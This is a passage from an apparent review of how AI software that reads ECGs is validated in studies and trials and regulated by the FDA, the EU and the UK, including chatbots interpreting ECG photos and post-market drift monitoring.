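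DeepECG relied mainly on hospital reports, which have this weakness because they often begin as computer drafts. Two cardiologists sorted 10,075 diagnostic statements into the 77 findings, and a language model then did the same with the written reports for most of the outside data. The language model sorted the sentences accurately, with an AUC above 0.999 for every finding but one, but the sentences themselves could still be wrong.

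When experts disagree, a third reader can settle the dispute, so that the hard ECGs stay in the study.

If the software looks for something that no reader can confirm from the trace, the reference standard has to be another test, such as an echocardiogram or an angiogram. The study is then weaker if some patients never have that test. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes a Taiwanese trial in which the software flagged 629 patients in the group whose doctors received alerts. Only 231 of them had an echocardiogram, and 79 of those had a low ejection fraction (50% or less). The published positive predictive value of 34.2% is 79 divided by 231. If none of the other 398 patients had a low ejection fraction, the true figure would be 12.6%.

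Published figures for the American EAGLE trial vary even more. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) give a positive predictive value of 19.5% in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, while *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, a review from December 2025, gives 71.1%. The lower figure seems to count every flagged patient, including those who had no scan.

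A single scan can also be done before the disease develops. According to the December 2025 review, people whom one network wrongly flagged for a weak left ventricle were five times as likely to develop one over the next five years. Such a flag is still wrong at the time, and an immediate scan will find nothing to treat, but it may be worth scanning the patient again later.

### DeepECG in eleven datasets

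The DeepECG study is a good example of broad external validation. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues tested the software on 881,403 ECGs from seven hospital systems in the United States and Canada and four public collections. They set the cut-off for each finding on the Montreal patients and kept it unchanged everywhere else, which is how a new hospital would use the software. The simpler of the two networks had an overall AUC of 0.992 in Montreal, 0.983 at the other hospitals and 0.980 on the public collections.

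These averages are less impressive than they look because they pool all 77 findings into one ranking. If one finding is present in 90% of ECGs and another in 1%, a program that ignores the trace and gives every patient a score of 0.9 for the common finding and 0.01 for the rare one would have a pooled AUC of about 0.95, although it can't tell any two patients apart. The AUCs for individual findings are more informative. The networks scored above 0.90 for 76% of the findings, so about 18 of the 77 fell below that.

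The AUC fell most in a dangerous category, heart attacks and poor blood supply to the heart muscle, from 0.984 in Montreal to 0.954 at the other hospitals and 0.867 on the public collections. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues don't single out a cause. The collections may define these findings differently. The researchers also applied a 1 Hz filter to recordings with heavy drift, above the 0.67 Hz limit that the 2007 American statement sets for this type of filter, and this could have altered some ST segments.

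On ECGs from a Canadian study of ageing, cleaning the signal raised the AUC from 0.828 to 0.995. But the method compares each recording with the average of its dataset and rescales the voltages to match Montreal's, so a new hospital would presumably have to supply a batch of its own recordings before it could rely on the software.

Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues also compared age groups and sexes, and describe the result as near-parity because sensitivity differed by less than ten percentage points. But if sensitivity were 95% in one group and 86% in another, the AI would miss cases nearly three times as often in the second. The study also has no results for children, few data from outside North America and no direct comparison with a panel of experts.

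### Patients who make the software look good

Even a large external validation study can mislead if its patients differ from those on whom the software will be used. Researchers often enrich a test set with patients who have the disease so that they don't have to wait for rare cases. This gives a fair estimate of sensitivity if the added patients are representative, but severe cases from a specialist clinic are easier to detect than early ones and can make the estimate too high. Using healthy volunteers as controls can make specificity look too high, because they rarely have the similar-looking conditions that cause false alarms.

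Enriching a study with patients who have the disease distorts its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are correct. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* compares prospective studies of software that looks for weak hearts. The PPV was 4.9% to 6.9% in outpatients and 32.0% to 83.3% in groups where the disease was more common.

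Specificity doesn't depend directly on prevalence, but it can still fall sharply in a new population. The same review describes a network that predicts death within five years. Its specificity was 75.8% at the hospital where researchers developed it and 32.8% among UK Biobank volunteers, so at that cut-off it flagged about two-thirds of the volunteers who survived.

Excluding noisy or unusable traces makes the software look more accurate than it is, as the four-hospital test of the Mayo Clinic's neural network showed. A fair study reports accuracy with and without those traces, the share of recordings rejected, and how many patients with rejected recordings had the disease.

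### How many patients

The outpatient study with the lowest PPV also had too few cases to measure sensitivity precisely. Sensitivity was 92.6% at the hospital where the researchers had developed the software and 63.6% at an outside hospital. The published percentages imply that only about 0.5% of the 7,645 patients had the condition, and they are consistent with the software finding 25 of 27 cases at the first hospital and 7 of 11 at the second. With 11 cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 89%, so the lower figure is weak evidence of a serious failure.

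The number of cases needed depends on the highest miss rate that would be acceptable. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that the software catches all of n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Therefore:

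p ≈ 3 / n

To show that the software misses fewer than 1 in 100 cases, p has to be 0.01, which takes about 300 cases without a single miss. At a prevalence of 0.2%, finding 300 cases takes 300 / 0.002 = 150,000 unselected patients. A few misses raise the number further:

| Misses in the study | Cases needed to show a miss rate under 1% | Unselected patients at 0.2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 150,000 |
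| 1 | 475 | 237,000 |
| 3 | 775 | 388,000 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 526,000 |

Even good software would often fail the smallest of these studies, which allows no misses in 300 cases. If the software's true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, its chance of passing is 0.995³⁰⁰, or 22%. For about an 80% chance, a study would need about 1,950 cases and would have to allow up to 12 misses. At 0.2% prevalence, finding that many cases would mean testing nearly a million people.

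These are numbers of patients, not ECGs, because misses tend to recur in the same person. A dataset as large as DeepECG's 881,403 ECGs would contain about 1,760 recordings of a condition with a prevalence of 0.2%, but from fewer patients. A separate result for older women or for one make of recorder would rest on a fraction of those patients.

Almost nobody will run a study of a million people before launch. A cheaper design measures sensitivity on several hundred confirmed cases from the archives of many hospitals, and false alarms on a separate series of unselected patients. This is a reasonable compromise if the archive cases include mild disease and poor recordings. Its main weakness is that archives contain only diagnosed patients, who may be easier to detect than patients whom doctors missed.

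### The intended users, then silent running

Once the software is accurate on its own, researchers can test it with the people who will use it. In a well-designed experiment, the same nurses, paramedics or general practitioners read ECGs with and without the software, several weeks apart. The ECGs must include enough that the software misreads to measure how often its errors mislead people. Researchers should record both the diagnosis and what each person would do for the patient, because the American trial of residents found a large effect on treatment and hardly any on the reading.

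Tests like this tend to make people more careful than they are at work, because participants know it is a test and see far more disease than usual. In silent running, the software reads every new ECG in the hospital, but clinicians don't see the results. Staff can learn how many recordings arrive in the wrong format, how many alerts a night shift would get and how often the software disagrees with the final report. Ribeiro and colleagues tested their Brazilian software for normal ECGs this way.

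*DeepECG* (Avram, 2025), a set of slides by the leader of the Montreal team, describes a platform that runs several models in this "shadow mode" while the version under trial stays fixed. The platform sends an automatic warning if performance falls by more than 10% over three consecutive days. This could quickly catch a faulty filter that affects every ECG, but it is much less useful for rare findings. Montreal records about 100,000 ECGs a year, or roughly 820 in three days, so a finding present in 1% of them would appear about eight times. One extra miss would then lower sensitivity by about 12 points.

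Silent running also has the same weakness as many accuracy studies, since only patients whose doctors order a scan get a definite answer. It can't show what doctors would do with the results either. Avram reports a pilot in which screening 10,000 patients would have raised diagnoses of structural heart disease from 241 to 453 in a year, an 88% increase that the slides give as 188%. The shorter waiting times are labelled "anticipated", so at least part of the benefit is a projection.

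### Trials of alerts

A randomised trial can show whether an accurate alert changes what happens to patients. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* found 11 prospective studies that had measured clinical effects. It also reports that most prospective studies of accuracy took place at the hospitals that had developed the software. The best-known trials before 2025 had encouraging results.

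In EAGLE, published in 2021 as *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, use of the AI slightly raised the number of new diagnoses of a weak heart. Another early study, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm*, used software to identify people likely to have undetected atrial fibrillation. Doctors found it in 10.6% of high-risk patients, compared with 3.6% under usual care. The first group wore a continuous monitor, which would find more atrial fibrillation in almost any group.

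ARISE, a Taiwanese trial from 2024 with 43,234 patients, tested alerts for heart attacks with ST elevation. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that the median time from arrival to balloon treatment fell from 96 to 82 minutes. The alerts went straight to the cardiologist on duty, so the software brought in a specialist sooner rather than replacing one. Their positive predictive value was 89.5%, compared with 12.9% for the conventional program, according to the December 2025 review. At 12.9%, about seven in eight alerts are false, and a cardiologist woken by them at night would soon respond less quickly.

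The strongest result comes from a trial with 15,965 patients of 39 physicians, described in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024). The software used the ECG to estimate each patient's risk of dying and warned the physician if it was high. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that 3.6% of patients in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one death fewer for every 143 patients. If the groups were equal in size, the true difference could plausibly be from 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points.

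The reduction was mainly in patients with a high-risk ECG (hazard ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90), which makes sense because only they triggered warnings. The 2025 review of randomised trials reports that the alerts cut cardiac deaths in this group from 2.4% to 0.2%. That is harder to believe, because few treatments work that well and the figure probably rests on only a few deaths. Several of the researchers declared a financial interest in the system. An independent repeat in another country would be very valuable, especially as a warning of death doesn't show the doctor what is wrong.

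Later trials have been more mixed:

| Trial | Patients | Outcome | With software | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE, United States, 2021 | 22,641 | New diagnosis of a weak heart, 90 days | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| ARISE, Taiwan, 2024 | 43,234 | Median time to balloon treatment | 82 minutes | 96 minutes |
| Mortality alerts, Taiwan, 2024 | 15,965 | Death within 90 days | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Low ejection fraction alerts, Taiwan, 2025 | 13,631 | New diagnosis of a weak heart, 30 days | 1.5% | 1.1% |
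| The same trial | 13,631 | Death within 30 days | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| TRICORDER, United Kingdom, 2026 | About 1.55 million registered | New diagnosis of heart failure, one year | Rate ratio 0.94 (0.86 to 1.02) | 1 |

In the Taiwanese trial, low ejection fraction alerts led to more diagnoses of weak hearts but not to fewer deaths (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.84 to 1.17). Drugs for a weak heart need longer than 30 days to show their full effect, so this is not strong evidence that earlier diagnosis doesn't help. But nobody has yet shown that this kind of alert improves survival.

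In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomised 205 British general practices and gave those in the intervention group a stethoscope that records heart sounds and 15 seconds of a single-lead ECG. They counted new heart failure diagnoses among all registered patients, including those never examined with the device, and found no increase.

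NIHR Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* reports that doctors diagnosed nearly twice as many cases of heart failure in patients they examined with the stethoscope. But the doctors chose whom to examine, presumably people who already seemed ill. Stats Chat (2026), a statistics blog, contrasts the trial's full results with early news reports based on a conference presentation.

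The device may still work. Doctors recorded 12,725 examinations among 701,933 registered patients, so they used it on fewer than 2% of them in a year. If the examined patients had been at average risk, doubling their diagnoses would have raised the total by less than 2%, too little for the trial to detect. One of the lead researchers said that some practices used it less over time because it added steps and fitted poorly with their record systems, a problem that an accuracy study couldn't have revealed.

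Ahmed and colleagues pooled three trials of alerts for weak hearts from 12-lead ECGs, with 37,467 patients. The alerts raised new diagnoses by 36% (12% to 64%), or one extra case for every 204 people screened, with hardly any change in the number of echocardiograms. They rate this evidence as high certainty in the text but low certainty in a table. The low rating seems closer to the truth, because clinicians knew which patients had alerts, and the smallest trial, in Nigerian women during or after pregnancy, gave everyone in the software group an echocardiogram at the start. Weak hearts were found in 4.1% of that group and 2.0% of the controls, and the extra scans could explain much of the difference.

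An alert can also speed up treatment without increasing the share of patients treated. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Potassium Abnormality Detection and Estimation* describes a randomised trial of warnings about high potassium, which can stop the heart. Among patients whom the software flagged correctly, the share treated within three hours rose from 41.6% to 69.1%. Among all patients, the share treated hardly changed (8.0% and 7.7%), probably in part because the software detected only 52.2% of cases.

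Several successor trials are under way. Ahmed and colleagues list AIM ECG-AI and ELEGANT as trials that had not reported by September 2026. DeepECG is part of two more. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* describes HEART-AI, which uses a version of EchoNext to decide how soon patients get an echocardiogram, and DAISEA-ECG, a primary care study that began recruiting in September 2025. HEART-AI is due to include 16,160 patients. Avram's slides give its main outcome as diagnoses within 30 days, while the later description expects diagnosis rates to double at 90 days. Readers of the final paper should check which outcome the researchers registered in advance. Both outcomes are diagnoses, so the effect on deaths and hospital admissions will remain an open question. DIFOCCULT-3, the Turkish heart attack trial, is unusual in making death its main outcome.

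### What published studies should report

Four reporting guidelines cover most of this sequence. They are checklists for authors, and journals often require them:

| Guideline | Type of study | What authors should report |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Building or testing a prediction model | Sources of data, reasons for the sample size, handling of missing data and rare outcomes, calibration, results in subgroups, access to code |
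| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | How researchers collected and divided the data, the software and its cut-off, the reference standard and who knew the software's answer, unclear results, possible bias between groups |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use on live patients, usually on a small scale | Who the users were and how they trained, how often they followed the advice, errors and harms, changes to the software during the study |
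| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | The software version, handling of poor-quality input, the skill that users needed, how the output affected decisions, an analysis of errors |

Reporting guidelines such as CONSORT-AI make a trial's flaws visible but don't prevent them. The Taiwanese researchers followed CONSORT-AI in the low ejection fraction trial, and their paper describes two weaknesses. They assigned patients to groups by a digit of the medical record number, so staff could have learned to tell which group a patient was in. The same physicians also treated patients in both groups, so they may have become more alert to weak hearts in the control patients. That would make the software's effect look smaller than it was.

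Even when a trial report follows CONSORT-AI, its results may not apply to the version a hospital is buying. Someone has to compare the version numbers and find out what has changed.

### A higher bar when nobody checks

The amount of evidence needed depends on who will look at the trace. If a cardiologist checks every ECG before anyone acts on it, the study mainly has to test whether cardiologists work faster or more accurately with the software. A finding the software misses is less serious if the cardiologist catches it, but the study has to show that they do, since experienced readers also accept wrong suggestions.

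If a nurse or general practitioner checks the trace, a validation study has to measure the accuracy of the clinician and the software together on ECGs that the software misreads, as well as the accuracy of the software alone. For hidden heart disease, which no reader can see on the trace, the study has to measure whether flagged patients get a scan and whether anyone treats unflagged patients as healthy.

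Software that acts alone should at least match the reader it replaces on each dangerous finding. An average across findings is not enough, because good results on common and harmless findings can hide a failure on complete heart block. Researchers should test the software and the reader on the same recordings and decide beforehand how large a shortfall they would tolerate.

A validation study can need fewer cases if it compares the software with whoever reads the recordings now instead of holding it to the 1-in-100 target. If technicians miss 5% of patients with a dangerous rhythm, 60 cases without a miss are enough to show with 95% confidence that the software's miss rate is below 5%. Technicians missed nearly half of the complete heart blocks in the DeepRhythmAI study, so software could be far from perfect and still improve on them, and requiring perfection would leave those patients with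 the less accurate reader.

There is still a case for requiring a program to outperform technicians rather than match them. A fault in a program can affect every hospital that uses it on the same day, whereas a technician's bad habits affect only that technician's patients. Once the technician is gone, there may also be nobody to notice the fault. A sensible standard would be for the program to be clearly better than technicians at detecting life-threatening findings, with a tolerable number of false alarms.

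Software used without specialist review also has to flag ECGs it can't interpret, and a study has to track what happens to those patients. The Mayo Clinic's network rejected about one ECG in eight. If a cardiologist is nearby, a rejected ECG causes a delay of a few minutes. In a clinic with no one to read it, the patient is left without a result, so unless staff repeat the recording or send it to a specialist, the study should count any disease in that patient as missed.

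## What regulators require before and after sale

Companies can sell ECG software without running most of these studies. Regulators ask for enough evidence to support the software's stated use in the stated patients, so what they require depends heavily on what the company claims.

### Why ECG software counts as a medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. The software has to meet all four of these conditions:

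- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring system.
- It works on medical information such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can check the basis of each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads the trace fails the first condition, because the FDA treats the voltages from ECG electrodes as a signal and the waveform as a pattern. The agency's examples show how far this reaches:

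| What the software does | Is it a device? | The FDA's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects atrial fibrillation (AF) in a waveform from a cleared recorder | Yes | It analyses a pattern and gives a specific diagnosis |
| Uses five successive intervals between beats to recommend follow-up for a possible irregular rhythm | Yes | Repeated measurements form a pattern |
| Uses ST changes written in an ECG report, plus blood tests, to find possible heart attacks | Yes | It gives a specific answer to an urgent question |
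| Uses a recorded diagnosis of AF to rank treatment options for a clinician | No, if the clinician can check the basis | It works on medical information and offers options |
| Gives recommendations to patients | Yes | The exemption covers only software for professionals |

The exemption from FDA review therefore applies only after someone has interpreted the ECG. Once a clinician, who need not be a specialist, has written "atrial fibrillation" (AF) in the report, the diagnosis becomes ordinary medical information that other software can use without review. Swedish primary care doctors accepted nearly half of the false AF and flutter labels, and unregulated treatment software would process such a label as if it were correct.

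Urgency also counts against an exemption. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry has no time to check the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows which products the agency is likely to pursue. The 2026 version is more lenient toward software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, but this doesn't exempt a program that diagnoses from a waveform.

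### De Novo, 510(k) and the chain of equivalence

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. By law, a new type of device starts in Class III, the strictest, however low its risk. *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Electrocardiograph Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022), the FDA order that covers Apple's ECG app, describes how a company can get such a device out of Class III. The company can make a De Novo request, and if the FDA agrees that the risk is moderate, it creates a new Class II device type with its own special controls (required tests and labelling). Later companies can use the 510(k) route by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate.

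The FDA received Apple's request on 14 August 2018 and granted it 28 days later. Its review of Viz HCM, the software for detecting hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, took about seven months in 2023. Later products in the class created for Viz HCM include EchoNext and an Anumana program that looks for cardiac amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart. According to RegDataLab's *510(k) K253801*, the FDA cleared the Anumana program in April 2026, 130 days after receiving the application.

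Clearing new products as equivalent to older ones can broaden a device type. The FDA defined the Viz HCM type as software that identifies "a single condition", but EchoNext flags several kinds of heart disease. The agency presumably counts structural heart disease as one condition, or assesses each flag separately. Either way, using EchoNext requires more trust than using Viz HCM.

A predicate can itself have reached the market by comparison with an older product, so a chain of equivalence can be long. In October 2026 the FDA cleared a new version of an ECG analysis library from Monebo, which has developed such software since 2002. Other manufacturers build the library into their own devices to find beats, measure heart rate and analyse the rhythm. Hodson (2026) reports the companies' claim that 51 later clearances can be traced through their predicates to Monebo's earlier libraries.

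Performance could decline over a long chain of successors if each program is compared only with the one before it. Suppose the first program has a sensitivity of 95%, and reviewers accept a successor as equivalent if its sensitivity is no more than two percentage points lower. After five successors, each with the largest permitted drop, sensitivity would be 85%. Comparing each successor with the original program, or with a fixed minimum, would prevent this.

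The count of 51 doesn't show that any such slip has happened. It also doesn't mean that 51 products contain Monebo's code, since a company can name a predicate and write its own program. Each applicant must meet current requirements for software and cybersecurity, and its product can be better than the predicate. The chain's main weakness is that the evidence for its first device may be thin by modern standards. Separately, a fault in a shared library could appear in several manufacturers' products.

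### What the special controls demand

The FDA created separate Class II device types for Apple's app and Viz HCM, with different conditions because Apple's app reports to the wearer and Viz HCM to a clinician. The FDA has applied the notification software class since 3 August 2023 and wrote it into the federal regulations on 11 September 2026, as Blankenship (2026) reports in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*.

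| | Over-the-counter ECG software (21 CFR 870.2345) | Notification software (21 CFR 870.2380) |
|---|---|---|
| First product | Apple's ECG app | Viz HCM |
| Risk from over-reliance | The user ignores acute symptoms, or stops or changes treatment | A clinician relies too much on the output when deciding on follow-up |
| Accuracy figures | Sensitivity, and either specificity or positive predictive value (PPV) | Measures such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive values |
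| Test sites | No minimum | At least three geographically diverse sites, separate from the training sites |
| Subgroups | No requirement | Results by site, relevant patient group and recording equipment |
| User testing | Users can work the device from its labelling alone, interpret the result and know when to seek care | An assessment of the risk that users misinterpret the output |
| Required warnings | Situations in which it may perform badly, and guidance on interpreting results | Do not use a negative result to rule out follow-up, and do not replace a full evaluation |

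The user test for over-the-counter software is the better designed of the two because it measures whether people with no training know when to seek care, which is the decision that matters when nobody else sees the trace. The rule lets the company choose the scenarios, but a good test would include a person with chest pain whose trace the software labels "sinus rhythm".

The accuracy requirement for that software is weaker. A company may report PPV instead of specificity, and it can raise the PPV by testing more people who have AF. The rule requires proof that the device can record an ECG good enough to analyse, but it doesn't set a limit on inconclusive results.

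Neither rule sets a minimum sensitivity. For notification software, the company has to justify its own performance goals in light of the risks of follow-up testing, so the FDA could accept Viz HCM, which misses nearly a third of the cases it is meant to detect. A fixed minimum might have kept it off the market, even though almost nobody was finding these patients from an ECG before.

The requirement for geographically diverse sites is also open to interpretation. The study behind Viz HCM used two hospitals in the Boston area and one in Salem, Massachusetts, less than 20 miles away. The hospitals served different communities, but results from them cannot establish how the software performs in Texas or on a Native American reservation. Only two of the 3,196 patients tested were American Indian or Alaska Native.

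### Arrhythmia detectors and technical standards

Software that raises an alarm for a dangerous rhythm, as a hospital monitor does, belongs to an older device type, the arrhythmia detector and alarm (21 CFR 870.1025). The FDA moved it from Class III to Class II in 2003 and made a guidance document its special control. Companies following that guidance test their software on standard databases and publish the results. The notification software rule excludes arrhythmia detection, so a company whose program does both must meet two sets of requirements.

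The usual test for rhythm software comes from IEC 60601-2-47, the international standard for ambulatory ECG equipment, and a related American standard, EC57. Both require the company to compare the software's labels with experts' labels on public recordings and report how many beats and episodes the software found, but neither sets a minimum accuracy. The best-known collection, the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, contains 48 half-hour recordings from 47 people, made in the 1970s. They total 24 hours of ECG, whereas the DeepRhythmAI study covered 211,010 days. Developers have had decades to tune programs to these recordings, and EC57 testing excludes the four with paced beats, although pacemakers are a known source of errors.

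The wider IEC 60601 series covers the equipment, with a general part on electrical safety and a specific part, IEC 60601-2-25, on hospital ECG machines, including how faithfully they reproduce the signal and how accurately they measure it. On a standard set of real ECGs, the program's QT interval may differ from the reference by up to 25 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of up to 30. If a program had no average error and the largest permitted spread, about half of its QT readings would be wrong by more than 20 milliseconds, which is enough to move a patient's reading across the threshold at which doctors stop a drug.

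Testing to the IEC 60601 standards is useful because it catches bad filters, noisy amplifiers and unsafe wiring, which a clinical study might miss. But compliance does not show that the printed diagnosis is right, and it offers no protection when someone photographs a printout and has different software read the picture.

### "Not intended to provide a diagnosis"

The FDA's definition of over-the-counter ECG software includes the sentence "This device is not intended to provide a diagnosis." A company that advertised its watch as a replacement for a doctor's diagnosis would therefore be outside its clearance and would need new evidence. The sentence also means that doctors should review the trace before treating the patient.

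The disclaimer has much less effect on the person holding the result. The watch still displays "atrial fibrillation", the name of a disease, and a frightened user may stop or start a medicine because of it. The FDA doesn't control how doctors practise medicine, so a doctor can prescribe an anticoagulant based on that label. Notification software has a similar disclaimer, but a general practitioner who sees no flag may still feel reassured.

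The disclaimer works well if someone qualified makes the diagnosis afterwards. In EQUAL, the Dutch smartwatch trial, clinicians reviewed every recording within a day. If nobody reviews the trace, the software's result becomes the diagnosis in practice, whatever the company intended. In that case, the best protection is the requirement to prove that users understand the result, because it deals with what people do.

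### When a patient gives an ECG to a chatbot

A general chatbot that interprets an ECG picture for a patient would fail the conditions for exemption because it analyses a medical image, often names a specific diagnosis, and gives its answer to a patient. The FDA's definition of a medical image includes pictures taken for other reasons if software analyses them for a medical purpose, so a phone photograph of a printout probably counts.

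But the exemption matters only if the software would otherwise be a device, which depends on how its maker intends it to be used. The law firm Mintz (2023) reads the FDA's rule on intended use to mean that a company can know people use its chatbot for medical advice without the chatbot becoming a device, unless the company promotes that use. Chatbot companies write their terms accordingly. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* reports that the terms for OpenAI's ChatGPT Health and Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare state that the products are not for diagnosis or treatment.

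The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard Law School, argues that such statements do not settle the matter. OpenAI advertises ChatGPT Health as a way to understand test results, which would include ECGs. The FDA can consider a product's advertising and design as well as its terms of use, so a product that invites users to upload medical records is harder to defend than a general chatbot that accepts pictures. A start-up that sold the same model as an "ECG reader" would almost certainly be selling a device.

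For now, the FDA does not regulate general commercial chatbots as devices, according to MedTech Dive, which also reported that none of the more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices the agency had authorised used generative AI. There is a reasonable argument for leaving chatbots unregulated, since they resemble search engines or medical textbooks and no company could validate one for every question a user might ask. However, a patient who trusts a wrong reading is in the same danger whatever the terms of use say. A chatbot can write a full ECG report without passing the tests of accuracy and user understanding required of a watch that gives only two or three labels.

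One workable compromise would be to regulate a chatbot's individual functions instead of the whole chatbot. A company could let its chatbot explain a report that a doctor has checked, but would have to block it from interpreting a trace unless the company had validated that function. This would be easier to enforce than a general ban on medical advice, but patients with no access to a doctor would lose whatever help the chatbot now gives them.

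In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI sold as a medical device. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. The paper is meant to address the problem that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

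Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the paper ranks a product by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. Explaining the word "flutter" would rank low on both. Telling someone with chest pain that an ECG is normal would rank high on seriousness, even if the chatbot took no action. The FDA suggests testing competence as medical schools do, first with benchmarks and then with real or simulated patients. For ECGs, the benchmark would have to include traces, since language models can answer written questions about ECGs well but misread a picture of one.

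The paper also considers whether the FDA should accept less certainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has offered this trade before but been reluctant to make it. Draft guidance on generative AI is among the FDA's top priorities for the year that began in October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

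### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices, whereas in the United States a company applies to a central agency, the FDA. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated. The company pays it to examine the device's evidence and the company's quality system, and can then put a CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.

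The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies diagnostic software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally Class IIa, but it is Class IIb if a wrong decision could lead to serious deterioration or surgery, and Class III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. EU guidance lists an app that analyses the heartbeat and informs a physician of abnormalities as Class IIb. By the same reasoning, software that decides who gets emergency treatment for a heart attack could be Class III, although companies can argue for a lower class if a clinician makes the decision.

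The EU's AI Act adds further requirements. It treats an AI product as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body, which covers nearly all AI software that interprets ECGs. The manufacturer then has to manage risks, show that its training and test data are suitable, keep logs and design the product so that people can oversee it. Those people have to be able to recognise automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Hospitals have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. The Act doesn't require them to be cardiologists, so a trained nurse might qualify.

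The AI Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later it also proposed taking medical devices out of the part of the Act that applies the duties directly, so that medical device law would mainly govern them. Manufacturers complain that the overlapping rules make them pay twice to prove the same thing. But the Medical Device Regulation covers training data and human oversight in much less detail than the AI Act, so removing the Act's direct duties would leave a gap unless the EU added them to device law.

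The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Great Britain still uses device regulations from 2002, based on older EU law, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU rules. The British regulator, the MHRA, accepts many CE-marked devices, so a device certified in Europe can often be sold in Britain. The government has long planned to put more software into higher risk classes. Meanwhile, the MHRA runs AI Airlock, a scheme in which it works out with companies what evidence an unusual AI product needs.

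### Duties after sale

US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. They usually have 30 days, or five working days if the public needs urgent protection. Hospitals must also report deaths linked to a device. The EU allows 15 days for most serious incidents, ten for a death and two for a serious threat to public health. Great Britain tightened its rules in June 2025 and now also allows 15 days for most serious incidents.

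Reporting systems depend on someone recognising that the device was at fault. A doctor who learns of a missed heart block will often blame the disease or a colleague, and missed diagnoses that go unnoticed are never reported. A company can also receive complaints and judge that the product is working as designed, as happened with the Zio AT.

After sale, a US manufacturer has to apply for a new clearance if a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but the manufacturer makes that judgement first. A predetermined change control plan reduces the uncertainty about whether a change needs a new application. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result the new version has to achieve. The FDA approves the plan along with the device. *Heartvue.ai, Innolitics Achieve FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Cardiac MRI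 Analysis Platform* (Hodson, 2026) describes such a plan for heart scan software, whose networks can be improved within set limits without a new application.

For ECG software, a sensible plan might allow retraining on recordings from a new make of machine, provided that sensitivity for each dangerous rhythm doesn't fall. It could not cover adding a new disease or turning a tool for cardiologists into one for patients. Each update would need to be tested on fresh recordings.

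Accuracy can also fall when the software stays the same, because hospitals replace their recorders and their patients change. US rules don't generally require makers of 510(k) devices to measure accuracy after sale, which would reveal this drift. In September 2025 the FDA asked for ideas on detecting it, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports. The agency's guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025, and Taylor lists finishing it among the agency's priorities. EU law requires companies to have a plan for collecting data after sale and, for Class IIa devices and above, to write regular safety reports, but they can meet much of this with complaints and published studies.

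A single hospital would struggle to detect a drop in an AI's sensitivity to a rare condition. If the condition is present in one ECG in 500, a hospital that records 160 ECGs a day would see about 29 cases in three months. A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would raise the number of missed cases from about three to six, which could easily be chance. A manufacturer that pooled results from 50 such hospitals would see missed cases rise from about 146 to 292, which is far too large an increase to attribute to chance. Regulators therefore have good reason to make the manufacturer responsible for detecting such drops, though it still needs hospitals to report which patients later turned out to have the disease.

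### Software that a hospital builds for itself

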